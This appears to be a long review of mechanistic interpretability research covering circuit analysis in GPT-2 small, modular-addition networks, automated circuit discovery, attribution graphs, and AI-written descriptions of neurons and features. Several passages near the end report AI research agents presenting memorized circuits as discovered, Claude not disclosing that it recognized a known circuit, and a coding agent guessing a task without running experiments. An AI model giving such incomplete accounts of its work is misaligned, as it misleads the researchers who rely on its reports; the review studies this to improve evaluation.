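A good explanation should also predict mistakes. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away. The model then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a third "John" instead made it slightly more accurate, so the extra sentence itself didn't cause the errors. They acknowledge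 that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, and that the circuit doesn't fully explain what happens inside the model on them. Still, they used the circuit to make a correct prediction about new text, which few interpretability results from that time can offer.

The circuit uses 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, but each head matters to it only at certain positions. Counted that way, the circuit is 1.1% of all the combinations of head and position. Most of the heads that write names to the output also affect predictions on repeated gibberish, so the circuit doesn't account for everything they do. It also leaves out the neurons. Ablating all the neuron layers after the first makes the model fail the task, and the paper doesn't explain why.

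The circuit covers only a tiny share of text. All the test sentences came from 15 templates, with names from a list of 100 and places and objects from short lists of common words. Each sentence had two people, one of whom gives or says something to the other. The measure also compares only two names. GPT-2 small gave the right name an average probability of 49%, and the circuit doesn't account for how the model spreads the rest over its vocabulary.

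Wang and colleagues compared their work to the study of model organisms in biology, where researchers learn about many species by examining one closely. Some of their findings do seem to be general. Backup heads show that a part can matter even if removing it changes nothing, which is a concern for every ablation experiment. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, developed Wang and colleagues' method, path patching, into a general way to state and test claims about which routes through a model matter, and used it to refine the explanation of induction heads.

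### A toy network explained almost completely

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, came much closer to a full explanation by studying a network that does only one task. They trained a one-layer transformer, with 4 attention heads and 512 neurons, to add two numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30% of them.

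The network learned to do addition by rotation. It turns each number *a* into an angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. The attention heads and neurons then combine the two inputs, using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

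For each possible answer *c*, the output weights use the same trick to rotate back by *c*:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

This cosine equals 1, its maximum, when *c* is the correct answer. With a single value of *k*, the best wrong answer would score about 0.998, which is too close to 1. The network therefore adds the cosines for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which all peak at the correct answer and mostly cancel out elsewhere.

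The researchers could check this against the network's weights. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. When they replaced the real outputs with this sum, the network did better on questions it hadn't trained on, and its loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance, so most of what the formula leaves out is apparently noise.

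This explanation does well on almost every measure of coverage at once, and no explanation of a language model comes close. The main reason is that the researchers knew how much there was to explain, since the network has one behavior and they could run every possible input. They could also recognize the algorithm because mathematicians had worked out the trigonometry long ago, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of how to continue an arbitrary paragraph.

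Even for modular addition, explaining how one network does the task doesn't show how other networks do it. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that a later team found transformers solving it with either of two algorithms. One, nicknamed "Clock", resembles the way people read a clock, and the other, "Pizza", is unfamiliar but understandable.

Though narrow, the explanation helped researchers study *grokking*, in which networks trained on this task first memorize the training questions and then, much later, suddenly start to get new ones right. Because Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies mattered, they could track the real algorithm separately from the memorized answers. They found that the algorithm had been growing steadily long before the jump, which came when training removed the memorized answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) then built on this analysis to examine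 whether networks learn the same algorithms for other mathematical operations. Defenders of case studies think they are meant to work this way, with a deep understanding of one network giving researchers something precise to look for in the next.

### One behavior, many circuits

More than one circuit in a model may be able to perform the same task well. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, used an automated search to find a circuit in GPT-2 small that does the indirect-object task with every other connection set to zero. They then ran the search again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of roughly 32,500 in the model. Both chose the right name every time, and they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those that appeared in either.

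After 20 such searches, the circuits had about 930 connections on average, but only 11 connections appeared in all of them. Eight other tasks gave similar results, with overlaps of 5 to 11% between pairs of circuits. Other search methods were unstable too. One gave different circuits when the researchers changed the order in which it examined the heads, and another did so when they changed only the names in the sentences.

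Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many valid mechanisms, all active in normal operation, and stress that circuits remain meaningful and causally relevant. Their evidence that these mechanisms are all active has a gap. Removing the first circuit from the model leaves 93% of the second circuit's connections in place, yet accuracy drops to 46%, about the same as guessing. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, we would expect the model to keep working. The missing 7% might be vital, or a circuit might be able to do the task in isolation without being what the full model relies on.

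Their smallest circuit has just three connections, which lead from the input through the first neuron layer and one attention head to the output, and it picks the right name 86.7% of the time. The head is one of the two negative name movers that Wang and colleagues identified, which lower the score of whatever name they attend to. In this circuit, the head gets no information about where to attend, so it probably spreads its attention evenly over the sentence. It would then lower the score of "John" twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" would score higher. The circuit can therefore get the right answer without most of the steps that the 26-head circuit describes.

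How similar the circuits are seems to depend heavily on the standard of success. In these experiments, a circuit passes if it ranks "Mary" above "John". For one search method, Chen and colleagues compared this kind of goal with a stricter one, which requires the circuit to match the model's probabilities for every token in its vocabulary. The two least similar circuits shared 6% of their connections under the looser goal and 34% under the stricter one. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the apparent stability comes from the stricter goal. But it also suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the looser test is too easy, so many different circuits can pass it.

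Hand-built circuits have some protection against this, because researchers check more than the final score. Wang and colleagues also looked at where each head attends and confirmed that the name movers copy names in general. These checks don't prove that their circuit is the only correct one, but a three-connection shortcut wouldn't have passed them.

### One dataset, several mechanisms

A single circuit can also combine the mechanisms for different tasks. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed two unrelated tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box, into one dataset and ran a standard automated search on Llama 3.1 8B. The circuit for addition alone had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the boxes, so the two tasks clearly use different mechanisms. But the search on the mixed dataset returned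 a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. A researcher could not tell from those scores that it was two circuits combined.

A circuit can also fail on a different version of the same task. Rai and colleagues wrote several versions of four tasks, for example with three people instead of two, or with passive sentences instead of active ones. In three models, they found a circuit for each version and tested it on the others. In only 43 of 136 pairs of versions did both circuits work on each other's sentences. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. The test was strict, since any drop larger than sampling noise counted as a failure. Some of the drops may therefore have been small, but others were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the score of a circuit for recalling the first object in a list fell from 0.93 to 0.27 when the question was about the eighth.

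In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs of versions of the indirect-object task had circuits that worked in both directions. This doesn't test the hand-built circuit directly, but it is a good reason not to assume that a result from 15 templates holds for other sentences about giving. By contrast, circuits worked in both directions for all nine pairs in the task of completing a repeated sequence, the standard test of induction. That task had only three versions, but the result fits the picture of induction as a simple and general mechanism.

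Rai and colleagues suggest first grouping the examples by which connections matter for each, then looking for a separate circuit in each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test. This makes circuits more accurate, but each one covers less, because a behavior that seemed to need one circuit may need several.

### Known circuits as answer keys

Defenders of case studies also argue that automated tools need something to be tested against. A tool for finding circuits should be able to find one that people already understand, and the indirect-object circuit has become the usual choice. The 2026 results complicate this test. If several different circuits can do a task, an unfamiliar result isn't necessarily a mistake, and a tool that finds the published circuit may still have missed others.

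A second problem is that an AI agent doing interpretability research may report a published circuit by repeating it from its training data instead of discovering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the indirect-object circuit, with its name movers, its S-inhibition heads and the numbers of particular heads. Both induction heads it lists are in the published circuit. The answer also refers to the published work, although it wrongly credits Anthropic. Fair tests need circuits that researchers have worked out but not yet published, so automated methods may create new demand for hand analysis.

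## How much more can circuit analysis cover when it is automated?

Analyzing a circuit means locating the components that matter for a behavior and explaining what each one does. Software can now do most of the locating, even for thousands of behaviors. AI systems have begun to do the explaining too, but less reliably, and a circuit that nobody can explain adds little to our understanding of the model.

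*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers had been finding circuits by hand. The researchers chose a behavior, prompts that produce it, and a number that measures it. They decided how finely to divide the model, for example into attention heads or single neurons, then ran repeated patching experiments to remove everything the behavior didn't need. Conmy and colleagues automated only the patching experiments, so researchers still had to explain the circuits themselves.

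### Cutting one connection at a time

Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), treats a model as a web of connections between components. The researcher supplies prompts that show the behavior, matching prompts that don't, and a threshold τ. ACDC then works backward from the output:

1. Start with every connection intact, at the component nearest the output.
2. Pick one connection into that component, and replace what it carries with what it carried on the matching prompt.
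3. Measure how much further this moves the predictions from the original model's, using KL divergence.
4. If the divergence rises by less than τ, cut the connection for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Do the same for the component's other incoming connections, then for each earlier component, back to the input.

One test of ACDC used sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. In the matching prompts, the first year ended in 01, so almost any two-digit ending would give a later year. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the result included all five types of component in their circuit.

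ACDC was less dependable elsewhere. On two tiny transformers that implement known programs, it did poorly when it patched in values from other inputs but recovered the circuits perfectly when it patched in zeros. On the indirect-object task, it missed the heads that lower the right answer's score unless τ was very small. Conmy and colleagues attribute this to relying on a single measure of success, which makes a search miss components that hurt performance. They also warn that the hand-built circuits they used as answer keys probably contain mistakes.

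ACDC is also slow, because it must rerun the model for every connection it tests. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so the method soon becomes impractical for larger models or for models divided into smaller components.

### The gradient shortcut

*Attribution patching* estimates the results of all these experiments at once. It relies on *gradients*, which show how much the output would change if each activation changed very slightly. A single backward pass, the same calculation that developers use to train models, gives the gradient for every activation. If *m* measures the behavior, then for each activation:

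estimated effect of patching = (replacement value − original value) × (gradient of *m* at the original value)

Suppose an activation is 2.0 on the original prompt and 0.5 on the matching one, and its gradient is 0.4. Patching it should lower *m* by about 0.6 (1.5 × 0.4). The researcher needs one ordinary run on each prompt to get the values and one backward pass to get the gradients. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains that this replaces a separate run for every substitution.

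In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the estimate to connections and removed those with the smallest effects. Averaged over several tasks, the remaining connections matched known circuits better than ACDC's did, and finding them took a tiny fraction of the compute.

The estimate assumes that *m* changes in a straight line between the two values. It can be badly wrong when an attention head already puts nearly all its attention on one word, because a slight change then has almost no effect, even though replacing the whole value might shift the head's attention elsewhere. A common remedy is to average the gradient over several points between the two values, which takes more backward passes but still far less compute than ACDC.

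Once searching takes so little effort, researchers don't even have to choose the behaviors. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built a pipeline that chose behaviors automatically and found thousands of circuits for them. These circuits consist of SAE features instead of whole attention heads, which makes the individual parts easier to interpret. This helped improve a text classifier, which did better on new data after a person looked through the features it relied on and ablated the ones irrelevant to its task.

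Thousands of circuits is far more than the handful people have built by hand, but the number of circuits doesn't measure how much of a model they explain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) object in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that this approach needs thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections to account for a behavior. Nobody could read even one circuit of that size in full.

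### How attribution graphs work

Anthropic's attribution graphs, the diagrams from *Circuit Tracing*, are meant to be more readable because each traces a single prompt. They are built using a replacement model that contains *cross-layer transcoders*. A feature in an ordinary transcoder contributes to the output of one layer's neurons, while a feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the neuron outputs of that layer and every later one.

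Cross-layer transcoders shorten the graphs considerably. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features, which cross-layer transcoders reduced to features in the first layer. But the original model may pass the concept from layer to layer, in which case the shorter graph leaves out part of the process.

The replacement model is a rough copy. The one built for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of the test prompts, although these left out easy cases where the original was more than 80% confident. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add *error terms*, which make up the difference between the real neuron outputs and the transcoders' version but can't be interpreted themselves. They also keep each attention head's pattern of attention the same as in the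 original model. The output then matches exactly, but the error terms guarantee this, so the match isn't evidence that the explanation is right.

With the attention patterns fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is a simple product, as it was for ordinary transcoders. But even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. The researchers prune it by removing the features and connections with the least influence on the output. Harder pruning makes a graph easier to read but leaves more unexplained, as in this example of a prompt that asks for an acronym:

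| Pruning threshold | Nodes left in the graph | Share of important inputs accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 87% |
| 0.9 | 137 | 83% |
| 0.8 (the default) | 55 | 70% |
| 0.7 | 27 | 58% |

The last column gives the share of the input to the graph's important nodes that comes from what is still in the graph rather than from error terms or pruned parts. (Anthropic calls this completeness, but it is unrelated to the ablation test of that name.) A stricter score counts only influence that someone can trace from the output back to the prompt without meeting an error term. On another prompt, cross-layer and ordinary transcoders scored 0.80 and 0.78 on the first measure. They scored 0.61 and 0.37 on the stricter one, because small gaps at each step add up over a long path.

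The researchers then group remaining features that have similar meanings and draw a simple diagram of the groups that seem most interesting. They chose not to measure how much of the behavior these diagrams explain, since the diagrams often leave out dull but necessary parts, such as features for "this is a math problem". The percentages above therefore apply to the pruned graphs. The diagrams that most readers see explain an unknown and presumably smaller share of the behavior.

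### How often the graphs help

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model, with a transcoder of 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for "capital" to raise the score of "Austin". There is also a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones in Haiku itself, it answered "Sacramento". This result is therefore evidence about the real model as well as its replacement.

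Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They wrote that even in the successful cases, the published findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The quarter is a rough impression, since the researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves what counted as satisfying. It doesn't mean the graphs explain 25% of the model, because a satisfying insight may explain only part of what happened on a prompt. They found, for example, that Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme before it writes the line, but they found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they looked at. For the other poems, they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned the rhyme or the transcoder had missed the plan.

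Other groups have since reproduced many of these findings on small open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reviewed this work in 2025 with researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organizations. They reported that in many cases the graphs contain too many error terms to trace the important circuits. They also noted that a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but can't directly show how it adds numbers in general. There is evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry, much as the modular-addition network does. Attribution graphs of the same task instead show many separate features that work like entries in a lookup table, so a graph can be accurate for a single prompt and still miss the general method.

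Because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graph also can't show why a head attended to one word and not another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended the graphs to show this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Gao and colleagues consider that progress, but say the results are rarely simple because the computation is often spread over many heads.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) reported a much higher success rate on a much narrower task. They wrote 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half about US states and half about countries, and had GPT-5 mini sort the features in each of Gemma 2 2B's graphs into groups. In 97 graphs, it produced a group for the middle step, such as "Texas". It missed the relevant features in two of the other graphs, and the third had none. Suppressing the group made the right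 answer less likely and amplifying the group made that answer more likely, so these features affect the answer.

But the 97% and Anthropic's figure of a quarter measure very different things. Patel and colleagues already knew which step to look for, and GPT-5 mini was given the question, which made the step easier to identify. Anthropic was looking for mechanisms that nobody had described, on a much wider range of prompts.

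### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers may not need transcoders. Arora and colleagues, whose subject-verb circuit had about 200 neurons, asked whether a model's own neurons could form circuits as small as those made of SAE features. Circuits made of neurons would have the advantage of needing no error terms.

The researchers used sentences with simple subjects, such as "The parents", and sentences with a second noun between the subject and the verb, such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb must agree with "secretaries". They paired each sentence with one that needed a different verb form. They used 300 pairs of each kind to rank Llama 3.1 8B's neurons by their estimated effect on the verb. They then kept the highest-ranked neurons, ablated the others, and tested the result on 40 new pairs.

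Two technical choices made the circuits small. Earlier studies had usually looked at the combined output of a whole layer of neurons. Measuring each neuron's own activation instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of calculating gradients closed the remaining gap with SAEs. It also needed one backward pass, while the team's previous averaging method needed ten.

The figure of 200 neurons makes the circuit sound simpler than it is. The researchers ablated only neurons, so the attention heads could still contribute to the task. And a list of neurons doesn't describe a mechanism, because it leaves out how they affect one another. When the researchers also pruned the connections between neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 of them to get above 80% faithfulness.

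The team also repeated Anthropic's Dallas study on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Automated tracing of the prompt found 257 neurons. The researchers read the descriptions that Choi and colleagues had generated for them and picked out 23 neurons with especially meaningful ones. These neurons fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", which matched Anthropic's categories. Strengthening or weakening any one of five groups changed the model's top answer. On most of the 50 questions in the full set, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

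Two methods found the same steps in two unrelated models, which is encouraging. But the researchers knew Anthropic's result when they chose the 23 neurons, and their explanation leaves out the other 234. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Training a model to have small circuits

Another option is to change the model. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero, so that each neuron could connect to only a few others. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task with the rest of the model ablated. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than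 those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

Some circuits are simple enough to describe completely. The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects opening quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

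Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. From the circuit, Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model leave out a bracket. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the researchers had no other reason to expect the mistake.

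Gao and colleagues explained only three tasks in this way, choosing circuits that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The method also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary training to produce a model of the same ability. They couldn't go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, whereas Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion weights. They conclude that training the most capable models this way won't be feasible.

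The researchers tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model alongside it, with a translation between the two models' activations at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other type. They suggest using this method on a narrow but important area, such as deception, instead of a model's entire behavior. Even so, they expect the circuits for complex behaviors to be so large that people would need AI to understand them. They also say that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

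### AI systems that explain circuits

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) automated the step in which the Transluce team had picked out neurons by hand. The system groups neurons that respond to the same words in the prompt and push the output in the same direction. One language model then describes each group and another scores the description, much as in Choi and colleagues' work on single neurons.

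The researchers compared ADAG's descriptions of eight groups in the Dallas circuit with an expert's. They scored each description by the correlation between predicted and actual behavior, so 1 is perfect. Both averaged about 0.78 on what activates a group, but ADAG averaged 0.81 and the expert 0.65 on how a group affects the output. ADAG had an advantage, though, because it kept the highest-scoring of 20 attempts at each description. The groups it found on its own were still useful, since ablating one labeled as the first token of a capital city changed the answer from "Austin" to "Texas". Transluce has also used ADAG to investigate a harmful response that an automated audit had found.

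These scores show whether a description predicts a group's behavior, but not whether the explanation of the circuit is right. To test that, researchers need circuits whose workings they already know. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark built from 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs. One, for example, reports what fraction of the letters so far are "x". The researchers used the programs to label the role of each of the 163 components in the circuits.

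Their AI agent, HyVE, receives a circuit that someone has already located and some examples of the transformer's inputs and outputs. It examines one component at a time, proposes what the component does, and writes code to test the idea by ablation or patching. If the test fails, it can revise the idea, up to a limit of three. It then assigns each component to one of five role categories, describes it in words, and says what task the whole circuit performs. Khan and colleagues tried four language models as the agent:

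| Model | Right category | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Right task | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The category scores overstate the agents' ability, because one category contains 72 of the 163 components and an agent that always chose it would score 44%. The description scores are more informative, and even the best averages little more than "partly correct". These scores are somewhat conservative, since two AI judges marked each description and the lower mark counted. But the circuits average only two components each, which makes them very easy compared with those in real models.

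The agents usually had reasonable ideas about what a component did, but often failed to test them properly. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, though nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its experiments often tested only part of the idea. Better coding models should reduce the number of code failures, but designing a complete test requires judgment about what would count as evidence.

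Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It named the right task as often as HyVE did with the same model. But it ran a causal experiment on only 15 of the circuits, and for four it guessed the task from the examples without loading the transformer. An agent can therefore correctly describe what task a circuit performs without learning anything about how the circuit works.

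The ranking changed when the agents described a circuit from a real model, the one Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. People judged the descriptions of its 10 components. Claude got eight right and two partly right, and GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had the highest description score on the benchmark, got seven wrong. Gemini often treated a component as a cause of the answer because the component's activations pointed to the answer, even when ablating it made little difference.

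Khan and colleagues left the indirect-object task out of the benchmark because of the memorization problem that *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes. Such memorization is easy to miss. Claude had memorized the exact heads in the indirect-object circuit, but never mentioned recognizing the circuit when it analyzed it as a research agent.

### What still needs people

People are still needed most to check whether an explanation is true. Khan and colleagues see their agent as an assistant that proposes roles and experiments, and they want failed or incomplete experiments to stay visible so that people can review them. People also make choices that affect what the tools find, such as the measure of success for an automated search and the number of groups ADAG makes.

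Patel and colleagues tried to automate even the choice of what to study. They generated attribution graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia and had GPT-5 mini sort the features in each. This costs around $50, at about five cents a graph. Sorting by hand takes one to two hours per graph, so 1,000 graphs would take a researcher six months to a year. GPT-5.4 then rated how interesting the graphs were. The researchers looked at the 10 it rated highest and judged two of them interesting.

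In one of the two, Gemma 2 2B completed "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", then continued with "of the Flathead River". Many river features were active at "Fork", although the text hadn't mentioned water. Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning the river's name. But "North Fork" is usually the name of a river, so the features might reflect only that association. Suppressing them and checking whether the model still names a river could help decide between these explanations.

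## How good are automatic descriptions of neurons and features?

Arora and colleagues found the "Texas" and "say Austin" neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by reading automated descriptions, so any mistakes in the descriptions carry over into their account of the circuit. AI systems have described every neuron in some language models and millions of SAE features. Many of these descriptions predict when a neuron or feature fires much better than chance, but not accurately enough for the predictions to replace its real activations in the model. Even perfect descriptions would cover only the concepts that have a neuron or feature of their own.

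### From a neuron to a score

Choi and colleagues adapted their procedure from Bills and colleagues, who worked on GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), describes the original procedure. GPT-4 wrote each neuron's description from the 20 excerpts, out of 50,000, on which the neuron fired most strongly. GPT-4 then *simulated* the neuron, using only the description to predict its activation on each token of other text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

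Choi and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to due dates and deadlines. The table uses invented numbers, on a scale from 0 to 10, to show what might happen on the sentence "Submissions are due September 1st".

| | Submissions | are | due | September | 1st | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 6 | |
| Prediction from "due dates or deadlines" | 2 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 0.89 |
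| Prediction from "dates" | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 0.35 |

Write *a* for the real activation on a token, *s* for the simulated one, and *ā* and *s̄* for their averages. The score is then

score = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*s* − *s̄*) / √(Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*s* − *s̄*)²)

For the better description, this is 48 / √(72 × 40), or 0.89. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and 0 means they are unrelated. The score ignores scale, so predictions half as large would get the same score. In practice, it is calculated over the combined tokens from ten excerpts, five on which the neuron fires most strongly and five chosen at random.

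Bills and colleagues also had a more direct test. They overwrote the neuron's activations with the predicted ones while the model ran, and measured how much its output changed:

ablation score = 1 − (change in output with predicted activations) / (change in output with the neuron's average activation)

A perfect description scores 1, and one that does no better than the average scores 0. This test takes a lot of compute, so they mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

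GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL scored poorly, with an average of 0.151 according to Choi and colleagues. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons weren't very interesting. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply when OpenAI tried to describe larger models.

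Neurons themselves may have been part of the problem. In one layer, where the average score was 0.147, Bills and colleagues searched for directions in the activations that were easier to describe. They described a random direction, adjusted it to fit the description better, and repeated the process. The average score rose to 0.718. Describable directions therefore exist, but the search selects them for being describable, so the model may not use them much.

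### Every neuron in Llama

By October 2024, Choi and colleagues had much better scores for the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They had GPT-4o mini write 50 candidate descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the candidates that scored best. The fine-tuned model wrote 25 candidates for every neuron. Llama's neurons can take positive or negative values, so each neuron got one description for its positive values and another for its negative values. One neuron has its highest values on phrases such as "east coast" and its lowest on places in the Pacific Northwest. The project cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

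The researchers compared these descriptions with a human expert's on 100 random neurons. They chose the best of four experts, who was one of the researchers and could revise a description to raise its score. The work took six hours. On new text, the automated descriptions scored an average of 0.61, and the expert's scored 0.55.

The AI-written descriptions might have had an advantage because the model that predicted the activations had trained on similar ones. They still scored higher with a model that lacked this training, but the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. Scores therefore depend heavily on which model makes the predictions, and 0.61 isn't directly comparable with the 0.151 for GPT-2 XL. The expert was trying to maximize the score but reached only 0.55, which suggests that a short phrase is often a poor fit for what a neuron does, whoever writes it.

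The scores also mostly reflect a neuron's strongest activations, because 20 of the 25 excerpts used to choose a description were the ones where it fired most. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviors they want to understand sometimes depend on weaker activations, which the descriptions may not cover. They also found "bible" neurons that fire on text unrelated to the Bible.

### Millions of SAE features

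In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) studied SAE features, which should be easier to describe than neurons. The team, mostly from the nonprofit EleutherAI, replaced simulation with simpler tests. In *detection*, a language model reads a feature's description and some excerpts, then decides which excerpts activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, each excerpt has certain tokens marked, and the language model decides whether the feature activates on those tokens.

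It helps to run both fuzzing and detection. One feature's description was about verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the language model recognized a marked "is" as the right sort of word. But it scored 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because "is" appears in many sentences and the description gave no good way to tell which of them activate the feature.

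At the paper's prices, writing a million descriptions would cost about $200. Checking them by detection would cost nearly $6,000, and the cheapest form of simulation would cost about $36,000. The team tested several hundred features, each on 100 excerpts that activated it and 100 that didn't. The table shows the median accuracy; guessing would score 0.5.

| What the descriptions are of | Fuzzing | Detection |
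|---|---|---|
| SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| SAE features in Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Neurons in Gemma 2 9B | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Randomly assigned descriptions | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The neuron results count only the 32 most active neurons on each token, which makes the neurons somewhat easier to describe. Even so, the descriptions of Llama's neurons were barely better than chance, which is hard to reconcile with Choi and colleagues' scores for the same family of models. The two teams used different models to write the descriptions, so their scores are only loosely comparable. Paulo and colleagues also drew their excerpts evenly from a feature's weakest activations to its strongest, and a description that fits the strongest ones may fail on the rest.

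No single way of choosing excerpts works for every feature. When given only the excerpts that activated one Gemma feature most strongly, the describing model described the feature as being about buffers, in the sense of something that separates or protects. When given excerpts from the full range of activations, it added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and detection accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, excerpts from the full range led to a vague description about prepositions and articles that scored close to chance, while the strongest excerpts showed that the feature was about food and leftovers.

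A feature also has to fire before anyone can describe it. When the team ran 10 million tokens of text through Gemma 2 9B, about 15% of the features in its largest SAE never fired. Using longer passages reduced this to 5%.

### Concepts that have no feature

Labeling every feature in an SAE doesn't produce a complete list of the model's concepts. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) found that Claude 3 Sonnet could name all of London's boroughs, but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. Someone who searched the labels for one of the other boroughs would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that the model didn't know about it. Labeling every neuron doesn't solve this either, because a model can spread a concept over many neurons, and the concept wouldn't appear in any of their labels.

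Nobody has a full list of a real model's concepts, so it is hard to measure how many lack a feature. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. They trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 features, on these activations. All four reached an FVE of about 0.71, which many researchers would consider respectable, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. The fourth, which allows only a fixed number of features to be active at once, recovered 43%.

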